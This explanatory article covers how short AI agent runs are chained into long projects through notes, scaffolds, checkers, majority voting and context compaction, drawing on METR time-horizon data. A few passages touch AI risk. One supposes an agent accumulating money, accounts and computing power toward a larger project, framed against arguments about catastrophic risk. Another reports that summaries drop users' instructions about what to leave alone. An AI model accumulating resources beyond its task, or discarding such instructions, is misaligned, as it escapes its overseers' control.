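# Chaining short AI episodes into long projects through memory, scaffolding and many instances

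## Episodes, task horizons and the question of longer projects

Large language models, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, work in bounded runs. A model follows an instruction for minutes or hours, reading, writing and using tools, and then stops. The next run starts blank except for any notes or files it can access from the earlier one. Many human projects, such as developing a drug or building a company, take far longer than one run. Engineers get around this limit by joining runs together. They have one run leave notes for the next, set many copies of a model to work on different parts of a job, or let a system do small paid tasks and spend the proceeds on larger ones. How much more AI can accomplish this way is an open question, and the debate usually starts from the length of task that a model can finish on its own.

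### A small project and its vocabulary

Suppose a neighbourhood tool library asks an AI model to build a web page where members can reserve tools. The job includes a database of tools and members, rules against double booking, reminder e-mails and some tests. A skilled programmer might need three working days for it.

An *episode* is one bounded run of the model, from a fresh start until it stops or its context is cleared. In one episode the model might read the library's request, set up the database, write the booking rules, run a few tests and stop. In the next episode it has only what it learned in training and whatever text it is given, so it doesn't remember writing the booking rules an hour earlier.

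That text has to fit into the *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The request, the code the model has opened, the error messages and the model's own earlier remarks all take up room in it. The tool library's code would fit comfortably, but a bank's code would be too large.

A model on its own only turns text into more text. The *scaffold* is the ordinary software around it that passes text in, executes the commands the model writes, returns the results, stores files and starts new episodes. Because the scaffold keeps the files, a database created in Monday's episode still exists on Tuesday. Evaluators usually call the model and its scaffold together an *agent*.

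An *instance* is one running copy of a model. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the weights, and a company can run as many copies from that file as its chips allow. One instance could write the reminder e-mails while another lays out the page. Both have the same training, but neither has access to the other's work unless the scaffold passes it along.

"Episode" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its results. There, an episode is the span over which training adds up the rewards. This span can differ from a single bounded run. For example, a developer could reward a model for the outcome of ten runs joined by notes, and a customer could then use that model for a single run. Chaining concerns the bounded run, while the training span matters for which goals a model acquires.

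### How evaluators put a length on a task

The standard measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), from the research non-profit METR, defined the term.

To measure the length of a task, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do it as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. Picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds, and repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Inferring the rules of a data conversion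 from examples and writing a script for it takes 56 minutes. A task that asks for a thirtyfold speedup of a trading simulation takes eight hours.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent then attempts the same tasks in six independent runs per task, with limits on time and the amount of text. A program scores the result. When a task is scored by degree, METR sets a threshold at the level of human performance and counts anything below it as failure.

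Finally METR fits a curve through the successes and failures. In the form that Kwa and colleagues use, the probability that an agent succeeds at a task of human length *t* is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

The fit gives two numbers for each agent, *h* and β. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The other number, β, measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

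A hypothetical agent might have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. That ratio of five is within the range Kwa and colleagues found for the models of 2025, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. β is then about 0.86, and the agent has a 61% chance of completing the three-day reservation page, a 24-hour task. Its chance is 36% on an 80-hour task and still 23% on a 160-hour task, if the curve holds that far out. Success falls gradually as tasks get longer, so an agent often fails on work well below its 50% horizon and sometimes succeeds on work well above it.

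A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may succeed every time on some and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, letting difficulty vary freely with the time tasks take humans. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two and thirty minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty was roughly linear in the logarithm of human time, which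 makes the recent part of the trend somewhat easier to interpret.

### Two things the horizon is often mistaken for

An agent's time horizon measures how long its tasks would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go where a person would try, look things up and try again. An agent with a 40-hour horizon might finish a 40-hour task overnight, while a much weaker agent can run for a week without producing anything useful.

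The time horizon also does not measure the size of the context window. Anyone can search ten million words for one sentence by splitting the text into pieces and searching them separately, and METR does not count this as a long task. A hard bug in two pages of code, however, may take days to find. The scaffolds that METR lists for its runs include Claude Code and Codex, which can replace a long history with a summary when the window fills up. A single measured attempt may therefore already span several episodes, so the horizon describes the whole agent and does not directly measure how much fits into one episode.

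### Where the horizon stood in late 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, used more tasks and newer models and estimated a faster doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

METR's latest assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is dated 20 November 2026 and evaluates public models on abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. Press accounts give the main results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

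The update also added open-ended work, on which the models did worse. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by reward works best where a program can check the answer, which may explain why models have advanced further in coding. Weakness at open-ended work matters more for long projects than the small share of such tasks in the test suggests, because deciding how to divide a project and which half-finished line of work to abandon takes judgment.

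The figure of "a working week" is uncertain. Estimates above about 16 hours have been shaky all year, and in May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart calling them unreliable with the tasks it then had. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. A strong agent also succeeds at nearly every task in such a suite, which leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which its success rate starts to fall. The resulting intervals were very wide. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra declined to take the figure literally, despite working at METR.

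The November suite adds much longer tasks, so it can measure longer horizons. The task lengths are again estimates, however, and any error in the human times causes an error in the horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that if METR's human times were off by as much as individual people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour estimate could then be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, so the rate of growth is more certain than the horizon at any one date. However, the data did not allow a test of whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which could distort the trend itself.

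### Shorter horizons on the companies' own work

AI companies have begun to count how often agents finish tasks assigned by their own researchers, and these tasks are far shorter. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published two days before METR's update, covers the use of coding agents inside the company. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the agents complete 46% of delegated research tasks that take people two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon for this work somewhere between two and three hours.

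The figures are smaller still at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal horizons with a METR-style horizon inferred from an index of many benchmarks. For the best models of 1 September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours. Naam gives this as 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. These multiples somewhat overstate the gap because they compare the companies' agents with the best model anywhere. Using the inferred horizon of each company's own model instead, Naam gets ratios of 33 and 41. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, and found that people were still involved in the parts that AI has begun to automate.

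Much of the difference probably comes from whose hours each side counts. METR's professionals start a task without prior context, as a new hire or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained the code on a small set of METR's own software issues, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At that ratio, a task that takes an outsider 40 hours might take an insider two to eight. If OpenAI's "two to four hours" refers to its own researchers' time, its 46% and METR's working week are roughly consistent.

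At 80%, the same correction still leaves a gap of roughly two to seven times, after dividing a ratio of 33 by 5 to 18. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, which are self-contained, have clear criteria and in most cases are known to have been completed by a person. A researcher may give an agent a task that nobody could do as stated. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks of equal length, and METR reports that success rates are substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The spread of OpenAI's numbers is consistent with this. If the 12 minutes and the two to three hours describe the same agents, the 80% horizon is ten to fifteen times shorter than the 50% one, compared with four to six times on METR's tasks in 2025. Length therefore seems to be a poorer guide to what an agent will get wrong on in-house work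 than on METR's tasks.

OpenAI itself has made a claim that sounds more like METR's. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That wording allows for a low success rate on the long tasks. For planning a chain of episodes, METR's figure is the better guide when each piece has clear instructions and an automatic test, while the in-house figures are better for pieces that lack them, as work usually does.

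### Why a long task is not the same as a large project

METR builds its task suite from coherent units of work that cannot be trivially split into independent pieces. For example, it would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or AI instances could each solve one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

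The tool library could require both sorts of work. Translating the finished page into forty languages, at an hour each, would take one person a full week, but an agent with a horizon of a few hours could do it easily. If two members could sometimes reserve the same ladder, and finding the cause also took a week, only this second job would test a 40-hour horizon, because it is one continuous piece of reasoning.

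This choice of tasks makes the horizon informative about difficulty but limits what we can infer from it. The horizon describes the longest connected piece of work that an agent can manage about half the time. It doesn't limit the length of a project that can be divided into shorter pieces. Such a project may still fail, because somebody has to find the division, the pieces have to fit together, and small failure rates add up over many steps.

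Most large projects are harder to split than the thousand problems but easier than the stubborn bug. The reservation page divides fairly well into database, rules, page and e-mails, provided that all four parts use the same definition of a reservation. A task that is "not trivially splittable" may still be splittable with a good plan, or with notes thorough enough for a newcomer to continue the debugging. How much of the world's long work can be split this way is an empirical question that METR did not design its measure to answer.

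### Succession, division and accumulation

Whether AI that works in short episodes can complete long projects comes down to three questions, and the answers may differ.

*Succession* concerns episodes that follow one another, and whether later ones can continue the work from what earlier ones left behind well enough for the chain to finish a task that none could finish alone. In the case of the double-booked ladder, Tuesday's episode would need to learn from Monday's notes which explanations have already been ruled out.

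*Division* concerns whether one instance can split a project into parts that other instances finish separately at the same time, and whether those parts then fit together. This is easy for the forty translations and harder for the page, where a misunderstanding about the word "reservation" might not surface until the parts are combined.

*Accumulation* does not require a large task. An agent might build small, separate reservation pages for a hundred paying clubs and gain money, accounts and computing power. Can such gains add up to enough for a much larger project, and does using them require the long-range planning that the small jobs did not?

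One argument against catastrophic risk from present AI is that a project able to kill very large numbers of people would take skilled humans months or years, far longer than any measured task horizon. If short episodes can be combined into projects that long through succession, division or accumulation, the horizon is not enough to support this argument without another reason, such as the difficulty of maintaining the same harmful goal from one episode to the next.

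## How errors multiply along a chain and how checking limits them

Suppose a project would take a skilled person 100 hours, and an agent has a 10-hour horizon, meaning it succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take that person ten hours. Reasonable estimates of its chance of finishing the project in one run range from one in a thousand to about one in eight, depending on how fast its success rate falls on longer tasks. Checking the work along the way can raise the odds much further, if the checks are good and failed pieces can be redone.

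### A constant rate of failure

The simplest model comes from the Oxford researcher Toby Ord. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting minutes by how long a person would need. Statisticians call this rate of failure the *hazard*. If it is constant, the chance of success on a task of length *t* for an agent with horizon *h* is

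$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. The 100-hour project is ten half-lives long, so the agent's chance of completing it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

One would expect a constant hazard if a task were a long sequence of small subtasks that all had to succeed. How finely the task is divided doesn't change its overall chance of success, since ten ten-hour pieces at 50% each also come to 1 in 1,024. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

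On this model, an agent is highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, or an hour and a half for the ten-hour agent, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, or about nine minutes. Ord found that the exponential curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own curve, though it has only one number to estimate instead of two. He called the result suggestive and left open whether it would hold for other tasks.

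### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

METR's figures fit a constant hazard imperfectly. If the hazard were constant, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a wider gap. Agents failed at short tasks more often than a constant hazard predicts.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant hazard after a reanalysis of METR's data with the next simplest model, the Weibull curve. In terms of the horizon, it is

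$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

When *k* is 1, this is the constant-hazard model again. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls with time, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour. Estimates of *k* were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for people.

Setting *k* to 0.6 in the Weibull curve raises the agent's chance of completing the 100-hour project from 0.1% to about 6%. METR's curve, with the same steepness as in the earlier example, gives 12%. The two curves agree in the middle, where most of the data lie, but differ at the ends. Ord notes that the 99% horizon is a twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, and that the data are not enough to tell which curve is right.

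A falling curve also doesn't mean that the hazard falls within any one task. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 5 hours and the other half 24 hours, each with a constant hazard, the average success rate would be 50% at 10 hours and 2.8% at 100 hours, nearly thirty times the rate under a single constant hazard. Almost all the successes at 100 hours would come from the easier half. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curves fitted to METR's data cannot rule out a constant or even a rising hazard within each task, however precisely anyone measures them.

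Agreement between repeated runs of the same task shows how much tasks differ from one another. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to measure these differences, no sign of a falling hazard within tasks remained, and the estimates for several of the stronger models suggested a rising one. The evidence for a rising hazard is fragile, because it disappeared in the newer data when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed with real people. It also depends on the assumption that the first ten hours of a 100-hour task are no harder than a separate ten-hour task.

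Zhao tested that assumption on small open models with a chain of arithmetic steps, each using the previous answer. Qwen3-8B got the same 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole problem, but in only 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a 48-step problem. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new problem, its error rate returned to about that of the short task.

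Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *H1*, found that joining tasks lowered accuracy more than independent errors would predict. They linked grade-school word problems so that the answer to one became a number in the next. A small model solved 82.8% of single problems, so independent errors would give 68.5% on pairs and 56.7% on triples, but it scored only 35.1% and 20.1%. Carrying a result forward seems to be a separate skill that training can improve. More training on single problems raised the score on pairs only to 39.4%, while training on chains of up to five problems raised it to 58.5%.

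These results support opposite choices about whether to split a project into shorter tasks. If the hazard falls during a task, each fresh agent starts again at the high initial failure rate, as the forum post *on economics of a s i agents* points out. With *k* at 0.6, the ten-hour agent succeeds at a one-hour task 84% of the time. Without checking, a hundred such tasks in a row would all succeed about three times in 100 million, while one continuous 100-hour run would succeed 6% of the time. If long tasks instead make their own early steps harder, as in Zhao's experiment, shorter pieces are more reliable, provided each one starts from a correct result.

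### Why agents fail on long tasks

Random slips are the most familiar explanation for failure on long tasks. Every action carries a small chance of error, and long tasks take more actions. Slips are easy to repair, since a second attempt will probably not repeat them. But they can't be the whole explanation, because the same model has very different horizons in different fields.

Long tasks also tend to require more judgment. A ten-line function has a clear specification, while a month of software work involves talking to the people who want the software and choosing a design that others can maintain. A model with poor taste in design will probably make poor design choices on every attempt, and automatic tests will seldom catch them.

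Many of METR's long tasks are problems in cryptography or machine learning that depend on experience in the field. Models know a great deal about both fields, so lack of expertise is probably a minor cause of failure in METR's suite. It could matter more in trades where little of the know-how has been written down.

Managing time is also difficult. To get the best result from an eight-hour machine-learning experiment, a model must decide how to use the remaining hours and computing power. Models have often misjudged how long their work takes and persisted with failing approaches. A scaffold can help by setting deadlines, but someone still has to choose sensible ones.

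Finally, a model may do worse because its own earlier mistakes are in its context window. Language models are first trained to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of errors contains more errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, called this *self-conditioning* and designed a task to isolate it. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

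Nearly all the models got the first step right. Without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by turn 15. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors in the history, the worse the models did at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still did worse when it had some.

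Models trained to reason before answering didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers each model could add in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 could add 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Those models are from 2025, so the counts are now mainly of historical interest. The task also isn't strictly sequential, since a list of numbers can be added in any order.

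The paper's title refers to a point of arithmetic that has held up better. If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects itself, it has a 50% chance of completing ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps without an error. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%, so an improvement that looks negligible on a single-step test can make a chain ten times longer.

Later work casts doubt on the finding that reasoning cures self-conditioning. According to the workshop notes *Trend 7 — RSI's failure modes are getting characterized* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), the paper *Contextual Drag* tested 11 reasoning models with one wrong draft in the context. Their accuracy fell by 10 to 20%, and they copied the structure of the bad reasoning even when they had recognized that the draft was wrong. Reasoning may protect a model better when it ignores its old answers, as Sinha's models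 did with the running total, than when it has to build on earlier work. A new episode that receives only a checked result avoids the problem because its context doesn't include the failed attempts.

### Checking each piece and trying again

The 100-hour project can be split into ten segments of ten hours each. The agent attempts a segment, and a checker accepts or rejects the result. If the checker rejects it, the scaffold discards the attempt and restarts the segment from the last accepted state.

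Let *p* be the chance that an attempt is good, and *f* the chance that the checker passes a bad one. The checker accepts good work with probability *p* and bad work with probability (1−*p*)*f*. In all other cases the agent tries again, so rejected attempts add to the cost but do not enter the final product. The share of accepted segments that are good is therefore *p*/(*p*+(1−*p*)*f*), and for all *n* segments to be good the probability is

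$$P = \left(\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}\right)^n$$

On average, the chain takes *n*/(*p*+(1−*p*)*f*) attempts. With a perfect checker, *f* is zero and the project always succeeds eventually. Ten segments at two attempts each make 20 attempts. For a project that would take a person 100 hours, that is at most as much work as a person would do in 200 hours.

| Arrangement of the 100-hour project | Chance that the whole is good | Average attempts | Hours of human work attempted |
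|---|---|---|---|
| One run, no check | 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| One run, checked only at the end, 5% of bad work passes | 1.9% | 20 | 1,960 |
| Ten segments, perfect checker | 100% | 20 | 200 |
| Ten segments, 5% of bad work passes | 61.4% | 19 | 190 |
| Ten segments, 1% of bad work passes | 90.5% | 20 | 198 |
| One hundred segments, 5% of bad work passes | 69.9% | 107 | 107 |
| One hundred segments, 5% passes, *k* = 0.6 | 38.8% | 118 | 118 |

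All rows but the last assume a constant hazard. The hours are upper limits, since an agent may abandon a bad attempt early.

A project's chance of success depends heavily on the checker's error rate. Over ten segments, a checker that catches 95% of bad work gives only a 61% chance of a sound project, while one that catches 99% gives about 90%. For a 99% chance, the checker could pass only about one bad attempt in a thousand. A proof assistant comes close to this standard because it accepts only valid proofs, provided people have stated the right theorem. A test suite passes any fault that its authors didn't anticipate.

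The timing of the checks matters as much. If the same checker, with its 5% error rate, examined only finished projects, it would accept about fifty bad ones for every good one, because good attempts are so rare.

Shorter segments help if the hazard is constant. With the 5% checker, one hundred one-hour segments give about a 70% chance of success, compared with 61% for ten segments, and they waste less work. Even shorter segments would add almost nothing, since the limit is about 71%. If the hazard falls as in the Weibull fit, one-hour segments fail more often than the constant model predicts, and the hundred-segment chain's chance of success drops to 39%, so the ten longer segments would be better. The agent has the same 50% horizon in both cases, so that horizon alone isn't enough to choose the best segment length.

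The formula assumes that every segment has the same *p*, that each attempt is independent of the last, and that the checker never rejects good work. If the checker wrongly rejected a fifth of good attempts, the chance of success with ten segments and the 5% checker would fall from 61% to 55%. The formula is too pessimistic in treating any accepted fault as fatal and in ignoring the possibility that later episodes could find and repair one.

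### A million steps by majority vote

A chain can also do without a separate checker if several instances attempt each step and the scaffold compares their answers. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move counts as failure.

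Each call to the model, the small GPT-4.1-mini, handled a single move. Its prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by *k* votes. If a correct answer with probability *p* competes against one wrong alternative, it wins the vote with probability

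$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Raising this to the power *s* gives the chance of getting through *s* steps. The lead needed for a fixed chance of success grows only with the logarithm of *s*. A model that is wrong one time in ten needs a lead of five votes for a 90% chance of completing a thousand steps, and a lead of eight for a million. If each call costs *c*, the expected cost is approximately

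$$\frac{c\,s\,k}{2p-1}$$

so it grows in proportion to *s* ln *s*, slightly faster than the number of steps. Giving each call several moves would make the cost rise exponentially with the number of moves per call, because the scaffold needs exact matches between answers and long answers rarely match.

GPT-4.1-mini was wrong about once in a thousand steps, and Meyerson and colleagues accepted an answer only once it led by three votes. They also discarded any response that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments). Very long responses were wrong about a tenth of the time, often because the model had become confused and was repeating itself. The system completed the puzzle without an error. One step took 18 rounds of voting because many responses mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one.

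The main objection is that people supplied the decomposition. The prompt gave a two-part rule that determines every move: shift the smallest disk one peg clockwise, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeat. The positions of the disks provide all the information needed for the next call. A short computer program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say that they were testing execution and took the definition of a step as given. The experiment is good evidence that an unreliable model can carry out a known procedure of almost any length. It doesn't show whether a model could find such a procedure for building a reservation system or developing a drug.

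They began to address that question in a smaller experiment, in which agents proposed their own ways of splitting up multiplication problems and other agents voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication is an easy case, though, because schoolbooks explain how to break it into steps.

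### When retries and votes do not help

Retrying helps only if the agent can solve the segment at all. In METR's data, 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, according to figures from Nguyen and Fithian that Zhao cites. If the runs were independent, about 60% of the sets would be.

Suppose the ten segments resemble the tasks near GPT-5's horizon in METR's tests, about a third of which it always failed. The chance that it can do all ten is then 1.7%. Even a perfect checker with unlimited retries can't raise the project's chance of success above this unless someone divides the hopeless segments differently. An imperfect checker is more dangerous on those segments, because the agent keeps trying until a bad attempt passes. If the checker passes 5% of bad work, this takes 20 attempts on average. A sensible scaffold would limit the retries and then ask a planner or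 a person to reconsider the segment.

Voting fails for a similar reason when all copies of a model tend to make the same mistake. If the right answer comes up 40% of the time and one wrong answer 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct result to 23%, and requiring a larger lead reduces it further. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this problem in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. The model made almost no errors on most steps, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time. Using the single-step method with voting, OpenAI's o4-mini could not reliably solve puzzles with more than 11 pieces a side, a size that takes only 143 moves.

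Pushkin and Abbé had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed, and combined the predictions from overlapping stretches. The model could often correct a wrong move once it saw where the move led, and o4-mini then solved puzzles with up to 13 pieces a side. Segments can therefore be too small, because an agent that sees only one step may lack the information to notice a mistake. Different models also tended to fail on different steps, so a checker that uses another company's model may catch errors that more copies of the same model would miss.

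Other faults appear only when the parts are combined, like the conflicting definitions of a reservation in the tool library's page. Ten segments form 45 pairs. Even if every segment were correct, a 1% chance of a hidden conflict in each pair would leave the whole free of conflicts only 64% of the time. A hundred segments form 4,950 pairs. In a well-designed project, the segments in most of these pairs wouldn't interact, but finer division still creates more places for a mismatch, and only a test of the combined system is likely to reveal it.

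Some steps can't be retried. An agent can rewrite faulty code as often as necessary, but it can't take back an e-mail to every member or restore a deleted database that has no copy. If one of the ten segments is irreversible and the agent gets it right half the time, the project's chance of success is at most 50%, even with a perfect checker and unlimited retries on every other segment. The check therefore has to come before the action. For instance, the agent can rehearse on a copy of the database, or a person can read the e-mail before it goes out.

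## Passing work on through notes, files and repositories

A chain of checked segments works only if each new episode can continue from the last accepted state. The files hold that state, but not the reasons behind it, the failed attempts or the remaining work. Engineers have tried several ways to write, store and retrieve text that records this missing information.

### One handoff, step by step

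Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a much-copied design ("harness" is another word for scaffold). The first episode, the *initializer*, only prepares the project. It writes a progress file, a list of features and a script that starts the application. It also sets up git, a version-control program that saves each set of changes (a commit) with a short message and can restore any earlier saved state. Every later episode is a *coder*, instructed to make one increment of progress and leave clear records.

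When Anthropic asked for a copy of its claude.ai website, the initializer listed more than 200 features. Each entry described something a user can do, gave steps for testing it and was initially marked as failing. For the tool library, one entry might be that a member reserves a ladder for Saturday and a second member then finds it unavailable. According to notes on a conference talk about the design (AI Engineer, 2026), the team stored the list as JSON, a strict data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text.

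Suppose an agent has just finished the booking rules in Monday's episode. Before stopping, it tests them, changes the flag to passing, adds a few lines to the progress file and commits the code. Anthropic asks for code that has no major bugs and is tidy enough for another developer to start on a new feature immediately.

The scaffold keeps these files and usually a transcript of the episode. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. All three coding agents load whatever an agent has written in its memory file into the next session as instructions. Deleting the file doesn't fully remove a note, because the transcript still contains a copy.

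Tuesday's episode begins with a fixed routine. In the version from walkinglabs' *Coding Agent Startup Flow*, part of an independent course, the agent confirms which folder it is in, reads the progress file and the feature list, looks at the last five commits and runs the start script. It then tries a basic path through the application, such as logging in and reserving a tool. If that fails, the agent fixes the problem before starting any new work. Otherwise it picks the highest-priority unfinished feature and works only on that until the feature passes its test or proves to be blocked.

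*autonomous coding*, a PyPI package built on the same design, gives 5 to 15 minutes for each coding session. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

### How much notes help a successor

*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) measured what a successor gains from knowing its predecessor's work. It used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from public code projects, where a fix counts if it passes the official tests. The open model Qwen3.6-27B started on 75 tasks that would each take a person between 15 minutes and four hours. KC and Budathoki interrupted it after its first edit, after its first test result and, if there was one, after its first edit following a failed test, which produced 181 handoffs. At each handoff, successors received identical files but different accounts of the earlier work.

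| What the successor received | Solved, Qwen | Median events, Qwen | Solved, Devstral | Median events, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4% | 99 | 34.3% | 175 |
| Files and the full record | 52.5% | 41 | 49.2% | 73 |
| Files and a free-form summary | 51.4% | 53 | 43.6% | 123 |
| Files and a structured note | 50.8% | 55 | 44.8% | 125 |

An event is one action or one tool result. All three kinds of account saved the successor a great deal of work, and a third model, Gemma, showed the same pattern. The effect on success was smaller. In 61 of the 181 handoffs, the predecessor had already fixed the bug, so the successor only had to leave the fix alone. In the 110 cases with work still to do, successors given only the files finished 14 to 24%, depending on the model, and the best form of handoff raised that to between 24 and 28%. These are small models, and many of the bugs were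 probably too hard for them regardless of what they knew about the earlier attempt.

An account of the earlier work helped most after a failed test. The files then contain a partial repair but no record of what failed or why the code changed, and a successor may well repeat the same failed approach. The double-booked ladder is an example of this situation. With files alone, the median takeover after a failed test needed 122 events for Qwen and 191 for Devstral. Adding context from the earlier work raised the share of solved tasks by up to 13 percentage points for Qwen and up to 19 for Devstral.

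### Compaction and what it drops

An episode can also fill its context window in the middle of a feature. Most coding agents then use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), when the text passes a threshold somewhat below the window's limit, the Codex scaffold sends the model the entire history with a fixed request to summarize it. Claude Code works similarly. Its summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*.

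*TraceLab* (2026) found at least one compaction in 9.7% of coding sessions. Those sessions averaged 3.7 compactions, and the top 1% of them had about 33 or more. Larger context windows would make compaction rarer, but there would still be a reason to compact, because models recall information less accurately as the window fills. Anthropic calls this *context rot* and reports it in all models, though to different degrees.

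The model has to choose what to keep before it knows what it will need. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a summary as a prediction about the rest of the session. Summarizing also involves rewording, which can make a guess look settled. For example, "The double bookings may come from the time zones" easily becomes "cause of double bookings: time zones".

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) measured what real summaries lose. A language model extracted 269 requirements that users had stated before compaction in 44 recorded coding sessions, each with at least one compaction. About 81% survived. Summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost feature requirement from the code it has already written, but the code doesn't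 record that the tool library asked it not to touch the membership records.

Later summaries draw on earlier ones, so a lost rule stays lost unless the user repeats it. If every compaction dropped prohibitions at the same 37% rate, only a quarter would remain after three compactions. The real share may be higher, since a rule that survives the first summary is probably one the user stressed. Codex warns users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. In April 2026, *Inside the Scaffold* compared the source code of many coding agents and found that only Gemini CLI checked its own summaries.

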